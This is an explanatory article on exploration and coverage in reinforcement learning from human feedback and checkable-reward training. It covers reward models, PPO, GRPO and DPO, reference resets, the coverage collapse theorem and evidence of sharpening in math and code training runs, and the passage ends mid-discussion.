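# Dataset reset and exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback

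## How does training on preferences work, and where does exploration come in?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its writing. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A second model learns from thousands of these choices to score responses. The language model then writes new responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

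Exploration is an older problem from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. A learner finds out the reward only for actions it tries, so if it settles early on a decent action, it may never find a much better one. Language models run the same risk because the only responses that get scored are those produced by the model or by whoever assembled its training data. One proposed remedy is dataset reset, in which the model begins some of its practice from the middle of a good existing response instead of from the request alone. Other remedies involve rewarding novelty or choosing more carefully which responses people compare.

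### Generation, one token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the text.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule that gives each next token its probability, so the policy simply is the language model. The *state* is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far. The finished text is the *response*. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, write the state at step $h$ as $s_h = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{h-1})$, where $s_1$ is the prompt and each $a$ is a token. Nothing random happens between choosing a token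 and reaching the next state, because the token just joins the end of the text. All the chance in the process comes from the policy's own draws, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi$ the policy. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the response gets longer, so a 40-token summary in which every token has a probability of 0.8 comes up only about once in 7,500 samples.

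### From a forum post to a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man says he is nervous about a first date the next day, when he and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he asks for tips. The prompt is the post plus an instruction to summarize it.

The team first fine-tuned a pretrained language model to imitate summaries written by the posters themselves. This model's summary of the post begins "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago". A later model, already trained on feedback, begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". A labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks one. If the labeler picks the second, which mentions that this is a first date, the training data gains one record, "second better than first",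 which doesn't include how much better it is.

Such records are noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' checks, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. So the usual approach treats each choice as a matter of probability. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption, gives every response a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and makes the chance of each choice depend on the difference:

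$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If two summaries have equal reward, each is preferred half the time. A summary whose reward is one point higher is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three points higher is preferred 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

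Nobody observes $r$, so a *reward model* has to estimate it. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the fine-tuned summarizer, adding a layer that outputs a single number for a post and summary. Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

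where $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ the summary that the labeler chose and $y_l$ the one that lost. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over the dataset. If the reward model puts the chosen beach summary one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts it one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores toward the right order.

### The objective and its penalty

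With a reward model in hand, the policy can practise on posts that no labeler has seen. The quantity to maximize is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\,[r_\phi(x, y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the responses the policy writes to prompts $x$ drawn from $D$, which here supplies only prompts. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy writes. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference. For example, a summary that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference did has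 about $2.3\beta$ points subtracted from its reward.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments and was trained on a narrow range of summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the same project, reports that optimizing harder against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse. One of its samples, about a would-be gymnast, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

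Stiennon and colleagues say the KL term also acts as a bonus for randomness, which encourages the policy to explore and keeps it from collapsing onto one kind of answer. The term does preserve variety, but only the variety of the reference policy, so it doesn't encourage summaries that the reference almost never writes.

### Two ways to update the policy

Policy-gradient methods learn from the policy's own samples. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the parameters $\theta$ move in proportion to

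$$A \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes token $a$ more likely in state $s$. The *advantage* $A$ measures how much better than expected the outcome was, so training makes the token more likely when $A$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. REINFORCE, the simplest version, sets $A$ to the reward minus a baseline such as the batch average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains another network, the value function, to predict the final reward from each state, so that different tokens in one response can have different advantages. PPO also stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once it has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the policy generated the sample. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has no value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts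 the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. When every response in the group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The summarization project used PPO, and OpenAI reports training for one million episodes, each consisting of one summary and its score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the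 prompt. That term is the same for both summaries of a post, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and the loss needs nothing but the two policies. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how many times likelier a response has become since training began, if the reference is the starting model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

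Each DPO step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Basic DPO never samples from the policy during training. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the probability of both responses often falls, with the rejected one falling further, and that researchers do not know well how this affects the model in practice.

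### Who labels what, and when

*Offline* training uses only a fixed set of comparisons that people label once, while *online* training continues to collect labels as the policy changes. Xie and colleagues describe online training as a series of rounds. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks one, the pair joins the dataset, and the next policy trains on the enlarged set.

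Sampling from the policy during training is different from collecting new human labels. PPO against a frozen reward model generates new summaries throughout training, but no person reads them during the run. If one is excellent in a way that no labeled summary was, the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. The summarization project falls somewhere between offline and online training. Stiennon and colleagues call their setting offline, but they alternated large batches of labeling with retraining, and the later batches included summaries from newer policies.

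Sometimes a response can be marked right or wrong without a labeler, by a program or against a known answer, as with code that has tests or a sum. This gives a *checkable reward*, and the policy-gradient method stays the same. As of 2026, preference training is a standard part of finishing a language model, alongside supervised fine-tuning and training on checkable rewards, and newer work concentrates on checkable rewards. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites an estimate that all training after pretraining uses 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

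### Coverage, and two kinds of exploration

How much any of these methods can learn depends on what turns up in the samples. *Coverage* is how readily a model produces near-optimal responses. Take a model that gives the best response to some prompt once in 10,000 samples. A batch of 16 samples contains it with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{16} \approx 0.0016$$

or about 0.16% of the time. A thousand samples raise the chance to roughly 10%, and even 10,000 leave it at 63%. This is poor coverage: the response is possible, and on an ordinary sampling budget the policy will almost never see it.

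For problems with checkable answers, researchers usually report a related figure, *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves. It measures the model's reliability when $k = 1$, and comes closer to measuring how many of the problems the model can solve at all when $k$ is in the hundreds or thousands. The values for small and large $k$ can therefore move in opposite directions during training.

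Most training runs rely on *passive exploration*, in which new responses come only from the policy's own randomness. Xie and colleagues class even the online form of DPO as passive, because it samples both responses in each pair from the current policy, with no mechanism that favors variety. *Active exploration* means deliberately producing responses that are expected to be informative, for instance by adding a bonus for responses unlike those already tried. Xie and colleagues argue for active exploration because judging is often easier than producing. A labeler may recognize a good proof or summary that they could not have written, so feedback could in principle make a model more capable than its labelers, but only if the model generates such responses for them to judge.

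### Starting from the middle

A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, so anyone who has saved a partial response can return to exactly the same state by feeding it back in. Given the Reddit post followed by "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling", the model will continue from there as many times as needed. Most physical systems, such as a robot halfway through a throw, can't be reset this way outside a simulator. Lambert makes a milder version of this point about GRPO, which suits language models because it is natural to sample many responses to one prompt, but not to take many actions from one fixed state in a robotic task.

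Standard practice hardly uses this freedom. It commonly treats the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action, which leaves no intermediate states to start from. Treating each token as a separate action gives a possible starting point after every token.

In a *state reset*, the policy continues from a chosen partial response (a *prefix*) instead of from the prompt alone. If the prefix comes from an existing dataset, this is a dataset reset. A *reference reset* is a different operation that replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the KL penalty with the latest policy and does not change where generation starts.

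## Why does the policy stop finding better responses?

When every response starts from the prompt, training can miss a much better response for two reasons. The response may be so rare under the starting model that no sample contains it. Or the starting model may write it fairly often, and training may then make it rarer by moving probability toward responses that are almost as good and far more common. These problems need different remedies, because a few dozen samples from the starting model would find a response that training later makes rare, but would almost certainly miss one that appears once in a million samples.

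### Responses that never turn up

Policy-gradient training adds up one term for each sampled response, and a response that never came up has no term. A stripped-down policy makes the consequence easy to see. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score $\theta_y$ for each possible response $y$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}}$$

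GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so without a KL term, a GRPO step doesn't change the score of any unsampled response. The probabilities of unsampled responses still change as the scores of the sampled ones change, but they all change by the same factor, regardless of quality.

A real language model uses shared parameters for all responses instead of a separate score for each, so training on one summary also changes the probability of similar ones. An unsampled response may become more likely because it resembles a sampled one that earned a high reward, but the update still doesn't depend on the unsampled response's own reward. The same is true of DPO, whose loss covers only the pairs in the dataset.

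Xie and colleagues turned this observation into a lower bound for online DPO. Their setting has one prompt and two possible responses, a better one with reward 1 and a worse one with reward 1/2. The starting model, which also serves as the reference policy, writes the better response with probability

$$p = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. At $\beta = 0.01$ that is about once in 268,000 samples.

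In the first round of online DPO, both samples are the worse response with probability $(1-p)^2$, which is at least $1-2p$. The labeler then compares two identical texts. The DPO loss on a pair depends on $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)$, which is zero for every policy when $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the same text. The loss is then $\log 2$ for all parameters, so its gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. The next round starts with the same odds. The probability that both samples are the worse response in all $T$ rounds is at least $(1-2p)^T$, which is about $1/e$, or 37%, when $T = 1/(2p)$.

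During all this time the policy earns an average reward of about 1/2. A policy that always wrote the better response would earn 1 and pay $\beta \log(1/p) = 1/8$ in KL penalty, so the switch would be well worth making. The formal result is that for any $\beta$ below about 0.087 there is a starting model from which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for up to

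$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That comes to 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, about 260 at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

The proof uses a different starting model for each $\beta$ and makes the better response rarer as the KL penalty weakens, because a weaker penalty leaves rarer responses worth pursuing. The growth in rounds therefore doesn't mean that a small KL coefficient slows learning by itself. The 134,000 rounds are the typical wait for a one-in-268,000 response when each round draws two samples. Larger batches would reduce the number of rounds but not the number of samples.

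The bound holds even with on-policy sampling, which draws responses from the current policy. Researchers often attribute the weaknesses of offline DPO to training on responses that the current policy might never write. On-policy sampling removes that mismatch, but there is none here because the current policy is still the starting model. Fresh samples from it contain the same worse response as the old ones. Xie and colleagues point out that PPO would fail on this problem for the same reason.

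Two later papers give more favorable results for learning without deliberate exploration, and both are compatible with the lower bound. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze on-policy DPO with large batches. They observe that arguments like Xie and colleagues' apply only to the period before the best response first appears. Once a batch is large enough to carry some information about the target, the next policy has better coverage, so its samples are more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor with each round. Constants aside, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, while any method that learns only from the starting model's samples needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, these are about $4.6C$ and $10{,}000C$ comparisons,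 respectively.

The difficulty is $C$, which measures coverage and sets the minimum batch size. In the worst case, $C$ grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. On a problem like Xie and colleagues', a batch above that minimum would already be large enough to include the rare response.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that draws one response from the policy that looks best on the data so far and the other from the reference policy. The paper proves that, even without an exploration bonus, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$. But for rewards between 0 and 1, the bound also includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about $3 \times 10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The factor comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the optimal policy's probability for each response within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$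 of the reference policy's. Sampling from the reference policy will therefore eventually produce every response the optimal policy is likely to give, but the bound allows this to take an enormous number of rounds.

### How the best response gets rarer while average reward rises

Kim and colleagues' result relies on each update improving coverage, but an ordinary policy-gradient step can reduce it, even when the best response is common enough to sample.

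In an invented example, a policy has one score for each of three possible responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. It starts with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. An exact REINFORCE step averages over all possible samples instead of a finite batch. With a learning rate of 1, it changes each score by the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus 0.82.

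| Response | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | +0.18 | +0.018 | 9.7% |
| B | 0.9 | 80% | +0.08 | +0.064 | 81.5% |
| C | 0 | 10% | −0.82 | −0.082 | 8.8% |

The last column is calculated by multiplying each old probability by $e$ to the power of the score change, which gives 0.1018, 0.8529 and 0.0921, and then dividing by their sum, 1.0468. The step raises average reward from 0.82 to 0.831, as intended, but it also makes A, the best response, slightly less likely.

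A's advantage is more than twice B's, but B is eight times as common, so B's score rises 3.6 times as much. Probabilities must sum to one, so a response gains probability only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average. That average is about 0.045 here, well above A's increase of 0.018. In effect, most of the probability that C loses goes to B, along with a little of A's.

If training continues, A falls to about 7.5% over about thirty steps. By then C has almost disappeared and the average reward is close to 0.9, so B is no longer better than average by much and A starts to recover. The further A has fallen, the longer the recovery takes. With C gone, A's score gains on B's by $0.2 \times \pi(A) \times \pi(B)$ per step. At 7.5% the gain is about 0.014, and A overtakes B after about a hundred steps. If A had fallen to one in a million, the gain would be 0.0000002 per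 step and the recovery would take millions of steps.

### The coverage collapse theorem

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the dip can become exponentially deep. They measure coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

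Here $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of highest-reward responses to prompt $x$, and a smaller value means better coverage. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a problem in which the starting model has $\mathcal{C} = 6$, so thirty samples would include the best response 99.6% of the time. They then run REINFORCE with exact gradients and any fixed learning rate $\alpha$ up to 1/5. If the policy is to get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum average reward and stay there from step $T$ onward, it must first pass through a policy $\pi_t$ with

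$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t} = e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t}}{\alpha \sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)$$

The $\Theta$ and $\Omega$ hide constants that don't depend on $\varepsilon$. Average reward rises at every step of the collapse, so someone watching only the reward curve would see nothing wrong until the curve flattened.

The construction resembles the three-response example, with two changes. The best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, and the runner-up has reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and probability 1/3, so their rewards are nearly equal. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over about $1/\varepsilon$ responses with reward 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the runner-up has reward 0.9997, and about 10,000 responses have reward 0, each with probability of about 0.005%.

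The collapse is so deep because there are so many worthless responses. In the three-response example, C was a single response with a 10% share, and its score fell quickly, but in the theorem's construction each worthless response is so rare that its score hardly moves. The policy reduces their combined share mainly by raising the runner-up's score, which also lowers the best response's probability. The best response's score rises too, but more and more slowly as its probability shrinks.

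The proof gives explicit constants. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and the largest allowed learning rate, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion, and training needs at least 57 billion steps.

This happens even with the exact gradient, which is what infinitely many samples would give, so sampling noise is not the cause. The exact change in a response's score is its probability times its advantage, so it is tiny whenever the probability is tiny. The gradient points in the direction in which average reward rises fastest from the current policy, and for a long stretch of training that direction shifts probability toward the second-best response. Earlier lower bounds for policy gradients started with an optimal response that was already rare, or relied on sampling noise. Huang and colleagues rule out both, so the problem must come from the path that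 training takes.

### Why a KL penalty to the starting model doesn't prevent it

Huang and colleagues' theorem holds for every strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, even though that model's good coverage in this construction should make the penalty helpful. This is because, with a fixed reference, any penalty strength leads to one of two failures.

A strong KL penalty preserves coverage but limits improvement. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy for the penalized objective in the construction earns an average reward of about 0.73, compared with 0.5 for the starting model and 1 for the best response. To allow a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, the coefficient can be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$.

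A penalty that weak offers very little protection. It gives a bonus to any response that has become rarer than it was under the reference, equal to the coefficient times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a response that has become a billion times rarer gets a bonus of at most 0.0045. The gradient then multiplies this bonus by the response's current probability, which is now tiny. So the penalty has a noticeable effect only after coverage has collapsed.

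The penalty does make some difference. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger lower bound for training without it, $\frac{2}{315\alpha} e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$ steps. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1/5$, this is about $4 \times 10^{25}$ steps, whereas the bound that covers penalized training is only about 680.

### Reference resets

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong and move the reference. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the latest policy $\pi_t$ becomes the new reference, and the target for the round is the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty to $\pi_t$. That problem has the same kind of exact solution that DPO starts from:

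$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and $\eta$ is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. This update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, not on how common the response is. The highest-reward responses get the largest factor, so their combined share of the probability can't shrink.

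In the three-response example with $\eta = 1$, the products are $0.1 \times e^{1} = 0.272$ for A, $0.8 \times e^{0.9} = 1.968$ for B and $0.1 \times e^{0} = 0.1$ for C. Dividing by their sum, 2.340, gives A a probability of 11.6%, up from 10%. B increases to 84.1%, C drops to 4.3%, and average reward rises to 0.873.

Repeating the update $t$ times gives a policy proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{t \eta r}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is exactly the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty $t$ times weaker. Resets therefore don't lead to a different place from a weak fixed penalty, but they reach it by a route along which the best responses never become rarer. If every round reaches its target exactly, the shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most

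$$J^\star - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{\log \mathcal{C}_{\pi_0}}{\eta\, t}$$

where $J$ is average reward and $J^\star$ its maximum. With $\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0} = 6$ and $\eta = 1$, about 180 rounds bring the shortfall down to 0.01.

Each round can only approximate its target policy with gradient steps, so Huang and colleagues call the scheme approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), after the classical optimization method that makes these updates exactly. If the KL divergence from each new policy to its target is small enough, the final shortfall is at most $\log(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0})/(\eta T)$ after $T$ rounds, and on most prompts the policy from every round produces optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model. This condition is strict; for example, with $\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0} = 6$, $\eta = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.01, the scheme needs about 250 rounds, each with a KL error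 below roughly 6 billionths, and the guarantee on optimal responses then covers at least 80% of prompts.

Each round also needs enough gradient steps to get near its target. The KL penalty has zero gradient at the reference, so the first exact gradient step after a reset is identical to a REINFORCE step with no penalty. In the three-response example, that step lowers A to 9.7%, and only later steps against the same reference raise it toward 11.6%. Resetting the reference after every step would therefore be the same as running REINFORCE without a penalty, and the policy would still collapse. Huang and colleagues note that common recipes take one to four gradient steps on each batch and either omit the penalty or treat it as a penalty toward a fixed reference. They recommend solving each round's problem more fully.

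They also ran both methods with exact gradients on a milder problem, chosen to make the plateau easy to see. The best response had a reward of 1 and started with a probability of 1/16. The second-best had a reward of 0.8 and started with a probability of 1/3, and 100 worthless responses shared the remaining probability. REINFORCE with a fixed reference reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. With a strong penalty, it took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps and 520 with a reset every 10.

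Huang and colleagues prove that sample-based methods need only polynomially many gradient steps and samples. For PPO without clipping but with reference resets, both numbers grow in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0}/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. This guarantee assumes that a response's score is linear in fixed features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of a pretrained model, and that the reward is linear in the same features. Similar guarantees cover two methods that skip the explicit penalty and fit $\frac{1}{\eta}\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ to the rewards by least squares. One of them follows the method that Moonshot used to train its Kimi models.

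None of these proofs replaces the penalty with PPO's clipping, which limits how much a single sample can contribute. Huang and colleagues leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

The factor $\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0}$ also shows the limit of reference resets, which preserve the starting model's coverage but don't add to it. If the starting model writes the best response once in 268,000 samples, as in Xie and colleagues' example, the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows in the same proportion.

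### How much this says about large models

The collapse theorem proves that REINFORCE fails on one family of problems, in which the runner-up is only $3\varepsilon$ worse than the best response. In the case that takes 57 billion steps, a policy that settled permanently on the runner-up would lose 0.0003 of reward. The proven bound soon becomes too weak to matter as the gap grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where the runner-up is 0.03 worse, the bound for penalized training is less than two steps. The simulated problem had a gap of 0.2, and training was delayed, but only by thousands of steps. The theorem therefore shows clearly how reward and coverage can diverge, but it gives much less reason to expect exponential delays when a great deal of reward is at stake.

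The example also treats each response as a single unit with its own score. A language model generates responses token by token, using the same parameters for all of them. Sharing parameters could reduce the collapse, since a gradient step that favors one good proof may also favor a better proof written in the same style. It could also worsen the collapse if the best response looks more like the bad ones. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist in realistic training because their example is so simple, but that is a conjecture, and testing it requires measurements from real training runs.

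The theorem also doesn't directly cover the other common algorithms. PPO and GRPO build on REINFORCE but also rescale advantages and clip updates. Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO is prone to the same collapse because it keeps the starting model as its reference and so has the same optimum as the penalized objective, but methods with the same optimum may take different paths to it. Kim and colleagues also keep the reference fixed in their analysis, and they find that on-policy DPO's coverage improves from round to round if batches exceed the threshold and each round's fit is exact. This doesn't contradict the collapse theorem, because their result is about the number of samples and the theorem is about the number of gradient steps. But neither result settles whether online DPO suffers from coverage collapse when the starting model's coverage is good.

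## Does this happen in real training runs?

Experiments on real language models show two patterns that resemble what the theory predicts. After training, a model's responses to the same prompt are often more alike, and most of the improvement is on problems the starting model could already solve occasionally. Most of the recent evidence comes from math and code, where rewards can be checked. There is less direct evidence about preference training, and it is older.

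### Diversity after preference training

A commonly cited 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarization and instruction following. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar kinds of input better, but their responses were much less varied. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) still cites that study for the finding that reinforcement learning reduces diversity, along with 2025 work by Song and colleagues in which diversity fell even on problems the model had not yet solved. The later result is more worrying for exploration, because the policy was narrowing its search before it had found a correct solution.

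A loss of variety after preference training is harder to interpret. A policy that has found an excellent summary should write it often, and if raters prefer typical text, a narrower range of responses will earn more reward. To show that exploration failed, researchers have to show that better responses existed and that training missed them or made them rarer. Nobody knows what the best summary of a Reddit post is, but a math problem has a known answer, so researchers can count the problems a model never solves.

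### Higher averages, same unsolved problems

Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) credit the team that introduced GRPO in 2024 with first noticing that training on checkable rewards can raise pass@1 without raising pass@k. In 2025, Yue and colleagues ran a larger comparison, covering six algorithms and several families of models with at least 7 billion parameters. According to the summary in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026), the trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them once the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. Researchers call this pattern *sharpening*.

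*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) breaks down one training run by question difficulty. The run trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on math problems and tested it on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, an American high-school competition. Noukhovitch labeled a question hard if the starting model failed it in all 32 attempts, and split the rest evenly into medium and easy. The starting model's average accuracy was 0% on the hard questions, 3.8% on the medium ones and 22.7% on the easy ones. Overall accuracy rose during training, mainly because the model improved greatly on the easy questions. At the end, it still failed most of the hard questions in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer, and proposes a remedy, Never Give Up, aimed at the hard problems.

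Thirty-two failures don't prove that a model can't solve a question. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it will fail 32 times in a row with probability $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%. The success rate on a hard question could therefore rise from 0.1% to 1%, and this test would usually miss the change.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a similar result with 64 attempts per problem. The starting model solved 20 of 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, none of which were among the ten that the starting model had failed to solve. The team canceled a planned longer run because of this. A difference of one problem in 30 could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that training added little than that it did harm. The team used a standard recipe and did not test much longer training with varied tasks and periodic reference resets,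 for which other researchers claim larger gains.

### Why easy problems gain the most

Part of the explanation is that the push on a response is its probability times its advantage, as in the three-response example. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the total upward push on correct answers is $p(1-p)$. This falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, which is about 25 times smaller.

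In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of weighting problems in training. One experiment used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in which a model has to fix issues in real software. The baseline was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so weights each problem by exactly $p(1-p)$. They compared it with two alternatives that favor harder problems. One, which they call Power, multiplies the advantage by a further $(1-p)$, and the other, MaxRL, divides it by $p$.

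They summarized the results with a slope $b$, using the fact that the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts falls roughly as a power of $k$:

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \;\propto\; k^{-b}$$

| Training | Weight on a problem | Weight at 50% solved, relative to 1% solved | Slope $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 0.39 |
| Dr. GRPO | $p(1-p)$ | 25 times | 0.34 |
| Power | $p(1-p)^2$ | 13 times | 0.39 |
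| MaxRL | $1-p$ | half | 0.37 |

At a slope of 0.39, ten times as many attempts leave 41% of the previously unsolved problems unsolved, compared with 46% at a slope of 0.34. The trained model's lead therefore shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Dr. GRPO also produced the largest general improvement across problems, so a model with a flatter curve isn't necessarily worse at the number of attempts people normally use. The other two weightings roughly kept the original slope, which suggests that sharpening depends on the training recipe rather than being built into reinforcement learning.

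Favoring the hardest problems isn't best either, because their rare successes give a noisy signal. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the best fixed weights for pass@100 peaked on problems solved 25% to 40% of the time. FADE, Decugis and colleagues' method, moves the peak to the policy's current average solve rate. It also gives failures more weight when the policy's token choices become too predictable. On LiveCodeBench, FADE beat the best fixed weights at every $k$.

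Matrenok and colleagues derive a similar remedy theoretically. They prove that optimizing pass@k under a KL penalty has the same solution as ordinary training with each problem's reward multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate on that problem. With $k = 8$, the multiplier is about 5.6 for a problem with a 5% success rate and less than a millionth for one with a 90% success rate. Their method, KAPPO, estimates these multipliers before training. Both kinds of reweighting still require at least one correct sample.

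### How progress on one problem can cost another

Slow learning on hard problems doesn't explain why a trained model would end up below its starting model at large $k$. The coverage collapse theorem doesn't explain it either, because it requires a runner-up with almost the best reward, and a right-or-wrong reward has no intermediate values. On a single problem, average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so the two can't move in opposite directions.

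Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models a policy that picks from a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. Liu proves that if each problem had its own policy, training with exact gradients would never lower the success rate on any of them. Sampling noise aside, any drop in success rate must therefore come from the problems sharing a policy.

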